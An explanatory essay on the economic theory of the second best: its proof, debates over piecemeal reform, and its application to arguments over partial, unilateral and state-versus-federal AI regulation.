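# The theory of the second best and piecemeal AI regulation

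## The second-best theorem and its proof

The theory of the second best belongs to welfare economics, which judges policies by their effect on people's well-being. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set it out in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They proved that when one flaw in an economy has to stay, correcting another can leave people worse off, even though the same correction would help if there were no other flaws. Governments mostly reform one thing at a time, and their rules for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to cover some developers, or one stage of development, or one country. Arguments that such partial rules can do harm have the same form as the theorem, though few people who make them mention it.

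### Terms

Welfare here means everything people gain from what an economy produces, minus all the costs to them, including harm to bystanders. An economy is efficient, or at a Pareto optimum, when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This requires many conditions to hold at once. One is that the price of each good equals its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

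A distortion is a departure from the conditions for an efficient economy. A monopolist, a seller without competitors, causes one by charging more than marginal cost. Distortions also come from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide, such as factory smoke drifting over neighbours. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, listed many other sources, including taxes, tariffs and missing information, and guessed that distortions affect close to 100% of economic activity.

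The first best is the best outcome attainable when every distortion can be removed, and the second best is the best attainable when at least one cannot. Suranovic, in *The Theory of the Second-Best*, instead uses "second best" for any market equilibrium with a distortion. Piecemeal policy corrects one distortion at a time and leaves the others as they are.

### A polluting monopolist

Suppose a single firm makes a good that pollutes. Demand is P = 100 − Q, so people buy a quantity Q of 40 when the price P is 60. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 of damage to people who neither make nor buy it. The full cost of a unit is 50. Another unit is worth making as long as some buyer values it at more than 50, so the right output is 50 units.

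Welfare at any output Q is 50Q − Q²/2, because the first unit is worth about 50 more than its full cost and this surplus falls by one with each later unit. Taxes and profits drop out of the sum because they only move money from one person to another. The formula can be rewritten as 1,250 − (Q − 50)²/2, which shows that welfare peaks at 1,250 when output is 50 and depends only on how far output is from 50 in either direction.

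Left alone, the monopolist produces 40 units. It limits output to keep its price up, stopping where the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to its private cost of 20. A government can correct the monopoly by bringing in competition, which drives the price down to private cost. It can correct the pollution with a tax equal to the damage. Or it can do both.

| Policy | Output, damage 30 | Welfare, damage 30 | Output, damage 60 | Welfare, damage 60 |
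| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither corrected | 40 | 1,200 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the monopoly removed | 80 | 800 | 80 | −1,600 |
| Only the damage taxed | 25 | 937.5 | 10 | 150 |
| Both corrected | 50 | 1,250 | 20 | 200 |

With damage of 30, each correction is the textbook remedy for its distortion, but either one alone makes things worse because the two distortions push output in opposite directions. Monopoly makes output too low and free pollution makes it too high, so together they produce an output of 40, not far from the optimum of 50. Introducing competition alone removes the monopoly's restraint on output, which rises to 80. Imposing the tax alone restrains output further, and it falls to 25.

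If the monopoly has to stay, the best tax is the one that makes the firm produce the right output. With a tax of t per unit, the firm produces (80 − t)/2. If each unit does damage d, the right output is 80 − d. Setting the two equal gives t = 2d − 80. When d is 30, t is −20, so the best policy is to pay the polluter a subsidy of 20 per unit, which brings output to 50 and welfare to 1,250.

The right-hand columns of the table repeat the exercise with damage of 60. The optimal output is now only 20, but the monopolist produces 40. Taxing the full damage while leaving the monopoly in place raises welfare from 0 to 150. That tax is still too high, though. The formula gives a tax of 40, which would raise welfare to 200.

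A tax equal to the damage, d, is better than no tax only when d is above 53.3. Without the tax, output exceeds the target by d − 40 units (once d is above 40). With it, the firm makes exactly half the target and falls short by (80 − d)/2. These two misses are equal when d is 53.3. Between 40 and 53.3, the full tax is worse than no tax, although some smaller tax would help. Below 40, any tax lowers welfare. The threshold of 40 is the gap between the untaxed monopolist's price of 60 and its cost of 20. Asch and Seneca had reached the general version of this result, which *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* takes further. They showed that charging a monopolist for the whole of its external cost can raise or lower welfare, depending on the size of that cost relative to the firm's margin of price over cost. They also noted that a partial charge may be better than none where a full one does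 harm.

The example understates the difficulty because both distortions act on a single quantity, so one subsidy can restore the first best. Turnovsky, in *Theory of Second Best*, notes that governments can sometimes neutralise a distortion completely in this way but usually lack the instruments to do so. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, explains why the second-best problem arises in tax cases only when there are at least three markets. If there are only two, and the price in one is stuck 10% above marginal cost, the government can correct relative prices by raising the other price by 10% as well. If a third good sells at marginal cost, no price for the second good can be in line with both of the others.

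### How the result became a theorem

Before 1956, economists had found separate cases of this problem, mostly in work on tariffs and taxes, and Lipsey and Lancaster collected them. Jacob Viner showed in 1950 that a customs union, whose members drop tariffs on one another's goods but keep them on everyone else's, can lower the efficiency of world production, because a member may stop buying from the cheapest producer in the world and turn to a more expensive one inside the union. Supporters of free trade had often argued as if any cut in tariffs must raise that efficiency. S. A. Ozga found in 1955 that when one country adopts free trade while others keep their tariffs, real income can fall both in that country and in the world.

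Tax theory had its own version of the second-best problem. An income tax leaves leisure untaxed and so distorts the choice between leisure and everything money buys, while a sales tax on one good distorts the choice between that good and all others. I. M. D. Little argued in 1951 that no one can tell in advance which is worse. W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague then worked out that, because leisure itself can't be taxed, the best taxes on goods are unequal, with the highest rates on goods that people use together with leisure.

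The phrase "second best" came from James Meade's *Trade and Welfare* (1955). The origin of the general theorem is less clear because the people involved remembered it differently. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) compares their accounts. Lipsey, then at the London School of Economics, was reading Ozga when he realized that many economists were discovering the same theorem in different forms. During their usual morning chat, Lancaster said he had long wondered why people stressed meeting selected conditions when nobody could ever meet them all. In Lipsey's telling, Lancaster found a proof that afternoon and sent it straight to the *Review of Economic Studies*. Lipsey meanwhile had told Harry Johnson, who helped to edit the journal, and had started working on a customs-union example and a survey of the literature. Johnson got them to combine their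 work.

Johnson gave a sourer account in a letter of 1972. He wrote that Lancaster had tried to secure priority with a hasty draft, and that the idea was Lipsey's and, really, Johnson's own. Gradoz does not decide who deserves the credit. The work was certainly hasty, since the published paper had so many mathematical slips that Lipsey and Lancaster both later reprinted a corrected version.

### The proof

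Let x₁, …, xₙ be the quantities of n goods. Welfare is a function F(x₁, …, xₙ), and a second function, Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, describes which combinations of goods the economy is able to produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for the productive capacity which that little more uses up. (They are the partial derivatives of F and Φ.)

The first best maximises F subject to Φ = 0. The standard method introduces a multiplier λ, the welfare value of a little more productive capacity, and gives Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every good. Dividing each of these equations by the one for good n removes λ:

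Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ  for every good i.  (1)

The left side is the amount of good n that people would give up for one more unit of good i, and the right side is the amount that producers have to give up to make it. At the first best, the two are equal for every pair of goods.

Now add a distortion that has to stay. For good 1 the two sides differ by a fixed factor:

F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ,  with k not equal to 1.  (2)

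A monopolist who always charged k times marginal cost would produce this, but real monopolists do not keep k constant. The one in the example charges three times its cost when untaxed (60 against 20) and 1.5 times when taxed (75 against 50, counting the tax as a cost). Athanasiou raised this objection in 1966. Lipsey granted the point but replied that the rule was an illustration, meant to represent any distortion a government cannot remove.

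The second best maximises F subject to both Φ = 0 and condition (2). That takes two multipliers, β for the first constraint and μ for the second, and the condition for each good becomes

Fᵢ = βΦᵢ + μHᵢ,  (3)

where

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The term Hᵢ measures how a little more of good i disturbs the two sides of condition (2). Dividing by the equation for good n as before gives

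Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ/Φₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βΦᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βΦₙ)].  (4)

Conditions (4) and (1) agree only if the two square brackets are equal. They would be equal if μ were zero, but then (3) would reduce to the first-best equations and F₁/Fₙ would equal Φ₁/Φₙ, which contradicts (2). So μ is not zero, and the first-best condition still holds for good i only if Hᵢ/Φᵢ equals Hₙ/Φₙ. That equality is not guaranteed in general, though it does hold when the distorted sector is separable from the rest of the economy in a strict mathematical sense.

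The sign of Hᵢ depends on the cross-derivatives, the terms with two subscripts. F₁ᵢ measures how the value of a little more of good 1 changes when people have a little more of good i. It tends to be positive for bread and butter and negative for butter and margarine. Economic theory implies that F₁ is positive, since more of a good is better than less, but it doesn't determine the sign of F₁ᵢ. The sign of Hᵢ is therefore undetermined, and so is the direction in which the second best departs from the old rule for good i.

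Lipsey illustrates the point with a small country that makes good X and imports Y and Z at fixed world prices. The tariff on Z has to stay, so people buy too little Z and too much X. The best tariff on Y depends on whether Y is a complement of or a substitute for the other goods, and in none of the following cases is it zero, as the first-best rule of free trade would require. If Y is a complement of X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z, because it discourages people from buying X. If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If Y is a complement of Z, the country should subsidise imports of Y, because that leads people to buy more Z.

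### What the proof establishes

Lipsey and Lancaster write that the remaining conditions are, "in general, no longer desirable", which is a claim about where the best attainable point lies. Their corollary about reform is that removing one distortion among many may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. This further claim depends on where the reform starts as well as where the best point lies. Suppose the best tax on some good, given the distortion that stays, is 5%, while the first-best rule is no tax. A government that abolishes a 5% tax does harm because it moves away from the best point, but one that abolishes a 50% tax will very likely do good.

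The proof does not show that partial correction usually does harm, because it contains no probabilities and no measure of how large the departures from the old rules are. The 1956 paper is worded a little incautiously on this point. One sentence states that the second best requires departing from all the other conditions, which is a stronger claim than "in general" or equation (4). Another denies that meeting more of the conditions is "even likely" to be an improvement. The algebra does not support a presumption against reform, so this sentence is best read as rejecting only a presumption in favour of it. Lipsey was more exact in 2012, stating that meeting one first-best condition is not sufficient to raise welfare, and that whether it does so depends on the particular market and its links to others.

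The algebra is not specific to goods and prices. Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that the theory covers all problems of maximisation, and Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, applies it to the balance between freedom, equality and security in an ideal society. Wiens also points out that F and Φ are continuous, so small changes in the quantities make only small changes in welfare. Getting as close as possible to the ideal seems safe in exactly these cases, as when a doctor says that half a dose of either medicine is better than none. But the theorem applies only if the constraint breaks one of the proportions in (1), and Wiens shows that some other obstacles to an ideal require no surprising adjustments.

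In 2012, Lipsey replied with a worked example to the argument that governments should keep to first-best rules when they know too little to find the second best. In his example, three goods are equally important to consumers, and one carries a 10% tax that has to stay. The best tax on the second good is then 4.6%. Following the first-best rule and abolishing that good's tax lowers welfare if the tax is below 9.6% and raises welfare if it is higher. If the fixed tax is 100%, the threshold rises to 61%.

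## When reforming one thing at a time is still justified

Governments can't remove every distortion, so after 1956 economists looked for conditions under which correcting just one is still a good idea. In an early answer, *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best*, Davis and Whinston (1965) argued that the ordinary efficiency rules still hold in a sector that does not interact with the distorted one. Economists call such a sector separable.

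### Sectors that do not interact

In the proof, separability requires that the amount of good i affhect neither the rate at which people would trade good 1 for good n nor the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Then the two numerators in Hᵢ, FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ and ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ, are zero, so Hᵢ is zero and condition (3) becomes Fᵢ = βΦᵢ. If the same is true of another good j, dividing one equation by the other gives Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Φᵢ/Φⱼ, which is the first-best rule.

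The rule holds only among goods outside the distorted pair. Because Hₙ does not vanish, the balance between good i and good n may still need to change. In Lipsey's example of three equally important goods, preferences are separable in this sense, but the best tax on the second good is not zero because that good competes with one taxed good and one untaxed good. If there were a fourth good of the same kind, separability would imply taxing it at the same rate as the second.

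Lipsey accepted that separability could justify reforming one thing at a time, but knew of few demonstrated cases of it, if any. Wiens likewise calls the assumption very restrictive for an economy with thousands of products. Tax theorists use it more. According to *Incentive separability* (2023), Gauthier and Laroque observed in 2009 that a standard efficiency theorem can apply to a separable group of goods on its own, regardless of what distorts people's other decisions.

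As Wiens shows, the first-best rules also still hold for all other goods if the obstacle fixes the amount of one good rather than a ratio. The extra constraint is then x₁ = c. Changing the amount of any other good doesn't affect this constraint, so no H term enters the conditions for those goods. A fixed ration is an obstacle of this kind, but a permanent 10% tax is not, because the amount people buy still depends on everything else.

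### Reforms that raise welfare

Other economists looked for reforms that raise welfare even when sectors interact. One is to shrink all distortions by the same proportion. In a small open economy with a single household, a proportional cut in all tariffs raises welfare if preferences meet a weak normality condition (roughly, that people buy more as they grow richer). Woodland describes this as the most general result on tariff reform. With many households, some could lose even if total welfare rose.

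The polluting monopolist shows why reducing distortions in proportion helps. The markup of 40 and the unpriced damage of 30 partly cancel, leaving the price 10 too high. If the government halves both distortions, with a tax of 15 and a price cap that leaves a markup of 20, the price becomes 55, only 5 too high. Welfare rises from 1,200 to 1,237.5, whereas fully correcting only one of the distortions lowers it.

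The other well-known reform starts with the largest distortion. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proved that cutting the highest tariff to the level of the second highest raises welfare in a small country, under these assumptions:

- Tariffs are the only distortions, and the set of possible outputs is strictly convex, which means that making more of one good costs ever more of the others.
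- There are no inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer.
- The good with the highest tariff is a substitute for every other good, in both consumption and production.
- Goods that the country does not trade are also substitutes for all others.

When all goods are substitutes, the best level for one tax lies between the lowest and the highest of the others. The highest tariff is therefore above its best level, and cutting it to the second highest won't take it below that level.

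Lipsey objected that the rule fails for complements. In his small-country example, if the import Y is a complement of the untaxed home good, cutting the tariff on Y to about the level of the tariff on Z does harm. Hatta's assumptions exclude this case, so it doesn't refute his result, but it shows how much the result depends on them. Lipsey also objected more broadly that results like these consider one kind of distortion at a time. Nobody knows how to cut monopoly power, pollution and missing information "in proportion". Such results also ignore innovation, though one firm with a large markup may do more research than two firms with small ones.

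Lipsey argued against the idea that two small distortions are better than one large one, but one of his examples does not work. He wrote that tariffs of 50% on both imports give less welfare than a tariff of 100% on one and none on the other. Under the welfare formula in the same article, the opposite is true unless the two equal tariffs exceed about 800%.

### When information runs out

These results all require some knowledge of how goods relate to one another. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1977) asked what a government should do without it. He argued that second-best rules are neither feasible nor optimal once the costs of information and administration are included. If a government has no idea whether distortions elsewhere make it better to go above or below the first-best rule, a condition he calls informational poverty, he advises it to keep to that rule.

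Suppose a tax has a first-best level of zero, but distortions elsewhere have moved the best level to either +10% or −10% (a subsidy), with equal probability. The loss is the square of the distance from the best level. A tax of zero produces a loss of 100 in either case. A tax of 5% produces a loss of 25 if the best level is +10% and 225 if it is −10%, an average of 125. Any other departure from zero also raises the average loss. The result depends on an assumption Ng calls concavity, which is that each further step away from the best level does more damage than the one before.

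Lipsey first attacked that assumption. If it held everywhere, a high enough tax on one good could drive the community's welfare to zero, but the damage stops growing once people stop buying the good. The curve may bend only at extreme tax rates, however. Lipsey found the turning point at a tax of 105.9% in a worked example in *Generality versus Context Specificity*. He conceded that this result had little practical value, but left open where the turning point would fall in more realistic models.

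Lipsey later objected that Ng's argument starts from an economy where the first-best rule already holds. If a tax now stands at 30% and the government does not know whether the best level is higher or lower, the same reasoning favours leaving it at 30%. Ng replied that if every status quo should stay, economics is useless for public policy. He would tax a smoky factory for its full damage without first studying distortions in the rest of the economy. In *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey answered that he would tax it too, because smoke is known to be harmful. The government therefore knows which way to move and is not in informational poverty.

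Lipsey and Ng, in *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, agreed that both theories are formally correct but disagreed about whether Ng's applies where a government is not yet following the first-best rule. They seem to disagree because they assume different kinds of ignorance. When losses grow with the square of the error, the safest choice is the average of the possible best levels. A government should therefore move to the first-best level if that is the average, but stay at the current level if the average is there, as it is under Lipsey's kind of ignorance. His kind is hard to believe when the status quo is extreme, because anyone who found a tax of 300% would have to think the best tax as likely to be above 300% as below it.

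Ng's version can fail too, because the errors may not be symmetric. If a good's substitutes all sell above cost, its own best price is probably above cost too, so the possible best prices are not centred on the first-best rule. The losses can also be asymmetric. If, in the example above, a tax that is too low does three times as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount, the best choice is 5%, halfway between the first-best rule and the higher possibility. Ng drew the curves as symmetric because a government in informational poverty doesn't know which way they are skewed. Where it has some idea, he recommends adjusting the rule, for instance by taking rail fares into account when setting road charges.

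### Advice without a general rule

By 2007 Lipsey held that there are no general rules for piecemeal improvement, but he did not conclude that governments should do nothing. He later explained in *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules* that he and Lancaster meant the theorem as a warning against using first-best rules as automatic guides. They never meant that governments must solve for the second best before acting.

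Lipsey recommends using judgment in particular cases, preferably with a narrower goal than everyone's welfare. Economists can say how to cut a pollutant by a given amount at the least cost, and then measure whether it worked. They could also see what was wrong at Ontario Hydro, an electricity company that for years charged the average cost of its cheap hydroelectric power and its more expensive coal and nuclear power. It kept building plants to meet demand at that price, although customers would not have paid what the new power cost.

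Arnold Harberger proposed a more systematic method in 1971. For a small policy change, only markets that are both distorted and affected by the policy matter. For each one, an economist can multiply the change in quantity by the gap between what another unit is worth and its full cost, and add up the results. Suppose a rule removes 10 units of an activity that does net harm of 5 per unit, for a gain of 50. If the rule also causes 4 more units of another activity, with net harm of 8 each, the loss is 32 and the rule still does 18 more good than harm. If it causes 7 more units, the loss is 56 and the rule does harm overall. Harberger thought that the relevant markets were usually few. Lipsey doubted this and wanted evidence case by case.

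Boadway, in *Second-Best Theory*, a survey of the field's first sixty years, credits Harberger's approach and cost–benefit analysis with bringing second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes. The early papers assumed a fixed distortion, while later work derives distortions from limits on a government's instruments or information. Boadway regards this later kind of analysis as a defining feature of modern public economics. It rarely yields simple advice, and Boadway noted in an earlier survey, *The Role of Second-Best Theory in Public Economics* (1994), that odd-looking policies such as quantity limits and benefits in kind can be efficient.

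Richard Wagner rejects second-best analysis altogether. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, he describes the theorem as a feature of one theoretical model, perhaps useful for blackboard demonstrations, and argues that public issues call for plausible reasoning rather than proofs. Wagner (2016) adds that equilibrium theory cannot capture how political enterprises seek profit within a society. Davis and Whinston (1967), in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best*, made a related complaint that most of the literature assumed an all-knowing and benevolent policymaker.

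Lipsey replied to critics of that assumption that the proof concerns the effects of a policy, regardless of who adopts it or why. He is close to Wagner on the limits of formal models, since he calls policy advice an art. Wagner's objection does not restore the older confidence in piecemeal reform, because the first-best rules come from the same blackboard model.

### Beyond economics

Wiens, who applied the theorem to the ideal society, thinks it could also apply to other judgments that weigh several criteria against one another, such as the choice between scientific theories. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) applies the model to how a community divides the work of inquiry. In the case of the ideal society, as in economics, the type of obstacle matters. If a society cannot reach the ideal level of equality, the ideal rule for balancing freedom against security still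 applies, but if it cannot strike the right balance between freedom and security, the rule for balancing freedom against equality may also have to change.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, doubts that the theorem is a reason not to get close to an ideal. The theorem concerns ratios between things that interact, and Schwarz suggests that things valuable in themselves do not interact in this way. If each adds its own value to the total, and more of it is always better, the best attainable state may also be the closest to the ideal. That is plausible, but only because closeness here already means having as much total value as possible. The argument gives little help to someone choosing between policies, because policies have their effects through things that do interact. Wiens, in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, accepts that an ideal can still be a suitable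 target for reform, but holds that the theorem affects how philosophers should choose one.

### Repeal is a piecemeal change too

The theorem applies to removing a rule as well as adding one, because either way one thing changes and the rest stays the same. In the monopoly example with damage of 30, repealing the pollution tax raises welfare if the monopoly remains and lowers it if the market is competitive. Lipsey describes a developing country that follows standard advice and abolishes its "distorting" sugar subsidy. Subsidised American sugar then wipes out the local industry, and its former workers stay unemployed.

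An economy without rules is not the first best either. In *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, Bhagwati (1969) includes among the established results of trade theory that laissez-faire is not optimal when markets are imperfect. Nor does the theorem favour leaving things as they are. Without the concavity assumption, Lipsey finds no general presumption for any piecemeal policy, "including maintaining the status quo". He does advise leaving a market alone when nobody has any idea which way to move, but his reason is practical, since research and enforcement cost money that governments can spend better elsewhere. This reason applies only while that ignorance lasts, and it counts against a repeal whose effects are poorly understood as much as against a new rule.

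Lipsey does presume that departures from competitive markets, whether by governments or firms, need good reasons. He bases this presumption on how market economies have performed against the known alternatives, not on the theorem. In his view, it rules out the massive tariffs that many developing countries once had, but not a carefully designed, time-limited tariff to protect a new industry.

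## The dispute over regulating AI in part or alone

No one in the dispute over partial AI rules appears to cite the theorem of the second best, but many participants make arguments of the same form, claiming that a rule would worsen a problem it leaves in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to a general statement. It lists market failures in AI, such as buyers' inability to tell well-governed models from badly governed ones, and warns that if a regulator fixed only one, that failure would re-emerge "through the channels of the rest". This claim is weaker than Lipsey and Lancaster's result, because a failure that comes back makes a rule useless but not harmful.

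Partial regulation covers only some developers, harms or stages of development. Regulation is unilateral when one jurisdiction adopts it and others do not. Either can cause displacement, which is an increase in the regulated activity where the rule does not apply. A rule backfires if it makes the outcome it targets worse than it would have been without the rule.

### How a partial rule could do harm

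In earlier debates about pausing AI, some people who feared the technology still expected a pause to do net harm if it bound only the leading or most careful companies. Developers do not bear the full consequences of the risks they create, and a partial pause would leave that distortion uncorrected for companies outside it. Those companies could catch up, so less careful developers would build more of the most capable systems. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, and developers could scale up abruptly when it ended. One reply was that the leaders were too far ahead for others to catch up. *We're Not Ready*, an older post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, supports a global pause enforced by regulation but leaves open whether a "partial pause" would be good.

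After an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Broughel made a similar argument in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The paper argued that pauses might slow well-meaning firms and give rogue states, terrorists or hackers the upper hand. Broughel compared the debate with the one in the 1990s over the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and took from it a distinction between preventing a danger and becoming resilient to it, chiefly by growing richer. The comparison does not concern emissions moving to countries outside the treaty. Resilience comes out ahead in four of the paper's eight scenarios, and prevention is clearly ahead in none. That count is weak evidence for resilience, since it ignores how likely each scenario is and how much is at stake.

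In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, applies the argument to countries. He objects to rules that restrain the development of more capable systems, but not to rules on how Americans use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but in his view nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. He therefore expects open societies to comply, and authoritarian states to comply only when it suits them. Koonin points out that countries withdrew or quietly revised their targets after the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, and he expects AI agreements to fare worse because military power is at stake.

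The uncorrected distortion in Koonin's argument is risky development abroad by people whom no court or electorate can restrain. A unilateral rule makes this worse if it lets them take the lead. He concludes that such rules will "produce outcomes contrary to their stated aims", but most of his argument supports only the weaker claim that they will fail to stop foreign rivals. A rule backfires only if it also slows American companies enough to change who leads, and the new leaders add more danger than the rule removes. Koonin estimates neither the slowdown nor the added danger. His example of training that nobody could detect is a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, which is small by the standards of the frontier companies his argument is about.

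Other critics worry about competition at home. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours holding off on new AI rules, argues that compliance costs keep smaller firms out of the market. A $1 million legal review takes 1% of a firm's yearly revenue if that revenue is $100 million, and 20% if it is $5 million. The uncorrected distortion here is market power, because a rule with large fixed costs protects big firms from new rivals. ICLE cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That estimate is about privacy law, and it does not show how many firms would stay out of the market.

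Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, but the exemption leaves a group uncovered, which is what critics of a partial pause worried about. Legislators who fear both effects have to trade one against the other.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) provide the closest parallel to the polluting monopolist in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. Inventors usually capture only part of the value of what they invent, so the market already rewards innovation too little. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that overly strong AI regulation makes this underinvestment worse. As in the monopoly example, two distortions push in opposite directions, with unpriced harm leading to too much AI development and uncaptured benefits leading to too little. A rule that corrects only the harm can therefore reduce development too much. Whether it does depends on the relative size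 of the two distortions, which may differ between, say, medical diagnosis and systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

### The case for acting alone

*AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) rejects the view that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. It starts with air pollution. Pollution from American power plants harms Americans, so the Clean Air Act can be worth its cost whatever happens in China. Climate change is a harder case because the harm is global, but a country that cuts its own emissions still gets cleaner air and slightly less warming, and Sunstein would also count the benefit to foreigners. American AI companies are already subject to fraud, libel and antitrust laws, and few people would suspend those laws until Chinese companies face similar ones. Sunstein would consider a federal commission that goes somewhat further than existing law,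 for instance on cybersecurity.

In the theorem's terms, Sunstein relies on separability. If both the harm and the effects of the remedy stay inside the country, a distortion abroad does not change the right domestic rule. Koonin accepts this for the domestic use of AI, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Sunstein and Koonin disagree about limiting frontier development. Sunstein's condition is that domestic rules must not be counterproductive, as a measure against AI-enabled cyberattacks would be if it also held back AI that defends against them. His commission would have to address serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering US interests. Koonin disputes whether any limit on frontier development can meet this condition, and Sunstein leaves that question to the commission's designers.

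In a comment on Sunstein's essay, a reader named Matt Reardon objected that AI differs from emissions. Many people in the AI debate assume that whoever first passes some threshold of capability takes everything, and that the same conduct has a small chance of ending in disaster for everyone. Emissions are a matter of degree. If one country cuts 100 tonnes and this causes 20 more elsewhere, the world still emits 80 tonnes less. In a winner-take-all race, a small delay might change who wins, and the loss would then be far out of proportion to the delay. Reardon did not claim to know that AI works this way. He added that some rules are worth having regardless of competition, but that the current debate is about rules strong enough to protect against extinction, and those directly affect the race.

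Some governments respond to the AI race by removing safeguards so that they can move faster. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this is self-defeating because it makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes. The first is that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and cites a review that found environmental rules had small effects on competitiveness, though that evidence may not apply to AI. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri expects it instead to spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls. If every country removes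 safeguards, all of them become more exposed to these dangers.

That collective result does not by itself show that one country gains by keeping its rules while others drop theirs. Each might still do better by deregulating, whatever the others did. Abiri's case for acting alone therefore rests on the claims about leads and costs, but the claim about leads also weakens it. If capabilities spread within months, deregulation gives a country little advantage, but a domestic rule also does little to delay dangerous capabilities unless other countries follow. Koonin uses the same rapid spread to argue against restraint, though it also gives him less reason to fear losing the lead, unless a lead of a few months is enough to win permanently, as it might be in the race that Reardon described.

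### Repairing the markets around AI

A third group would regulate without waiting for China or better evidence, but thinks rules for AI companies alone cover too little. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say governments build up regulatory debt when they stretch old laws over new industries. The term is adapted from "technical debt" in programming, which builds up when engineers patch software in a hurry and makes each later feature harder to add.

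AI developers train their models on rented cloud computers, using data from websites, social media and data brokers, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that because Congress never regulated the problems in those markets, a few companies now dominate them, disclose little and track people widely. They write that rules for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary today but will be "wholly incomplete". They want an expert agency to oversee safety testing, competition and data protection together.

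They draw a comparison with FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, which several technology executives have praised as a model for AI. To the extent that FINRA works, it does so because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency. An AI equivalent would have no such law to enforce and no agency supervising it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that rules for AI and rules for the markets around it work better together. They do not claim that frontier rules do harm by themselves. To turn their argument into a second-best objection, someone would have to show how a frontier rule makes a neighbouring market worse. ICLE's point about fixed costs is one candidate, since costly safety duties could push small developers to sell themselves to the cloud companies. The theorem does not guarantee that Ramzanali and Lenhart's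 remedy would improve matters either, because a package that leaves other distortions in place is still piecemeal.

### State laws and the federal bills

These positions bear on a choice Congress faced in December 2026 about what a federal AI law should do to existing state laws. Two of these state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the biggest frontier companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Illinois will soon require such companies to use outside auditors, and that California will soon start designating organisations to verify AI risks.

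In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would preempt, or override, state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft applied to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

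By 4 December the main proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| Bill | Backers | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
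| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; the only one with a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

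ICLE wants Congress to preempt state laws on the design, training and testing of models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud or discrimination. Developers can't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country. ICLE argues that this leads to too much regulation, because that state gets the benefits of its rule but ignores the costs to other states. But other states can benefit from the rule too. If a California rule prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it protects live outside California, so a state that ignores outsiders may regulate too little.

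ICLE's premise also weakens the concern that state laws will push risky work elsewhere in the United States. If developers cannot escape the strictest state's rules, they cannot avoid them by moving that work to a laxer state. State laws then come close to a common rule for all competing developers, except small firms below the thresholds and foreign firms that do not serve those states. Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard amounts to repealing them, which is as much a piecemeal change as passing a new law.

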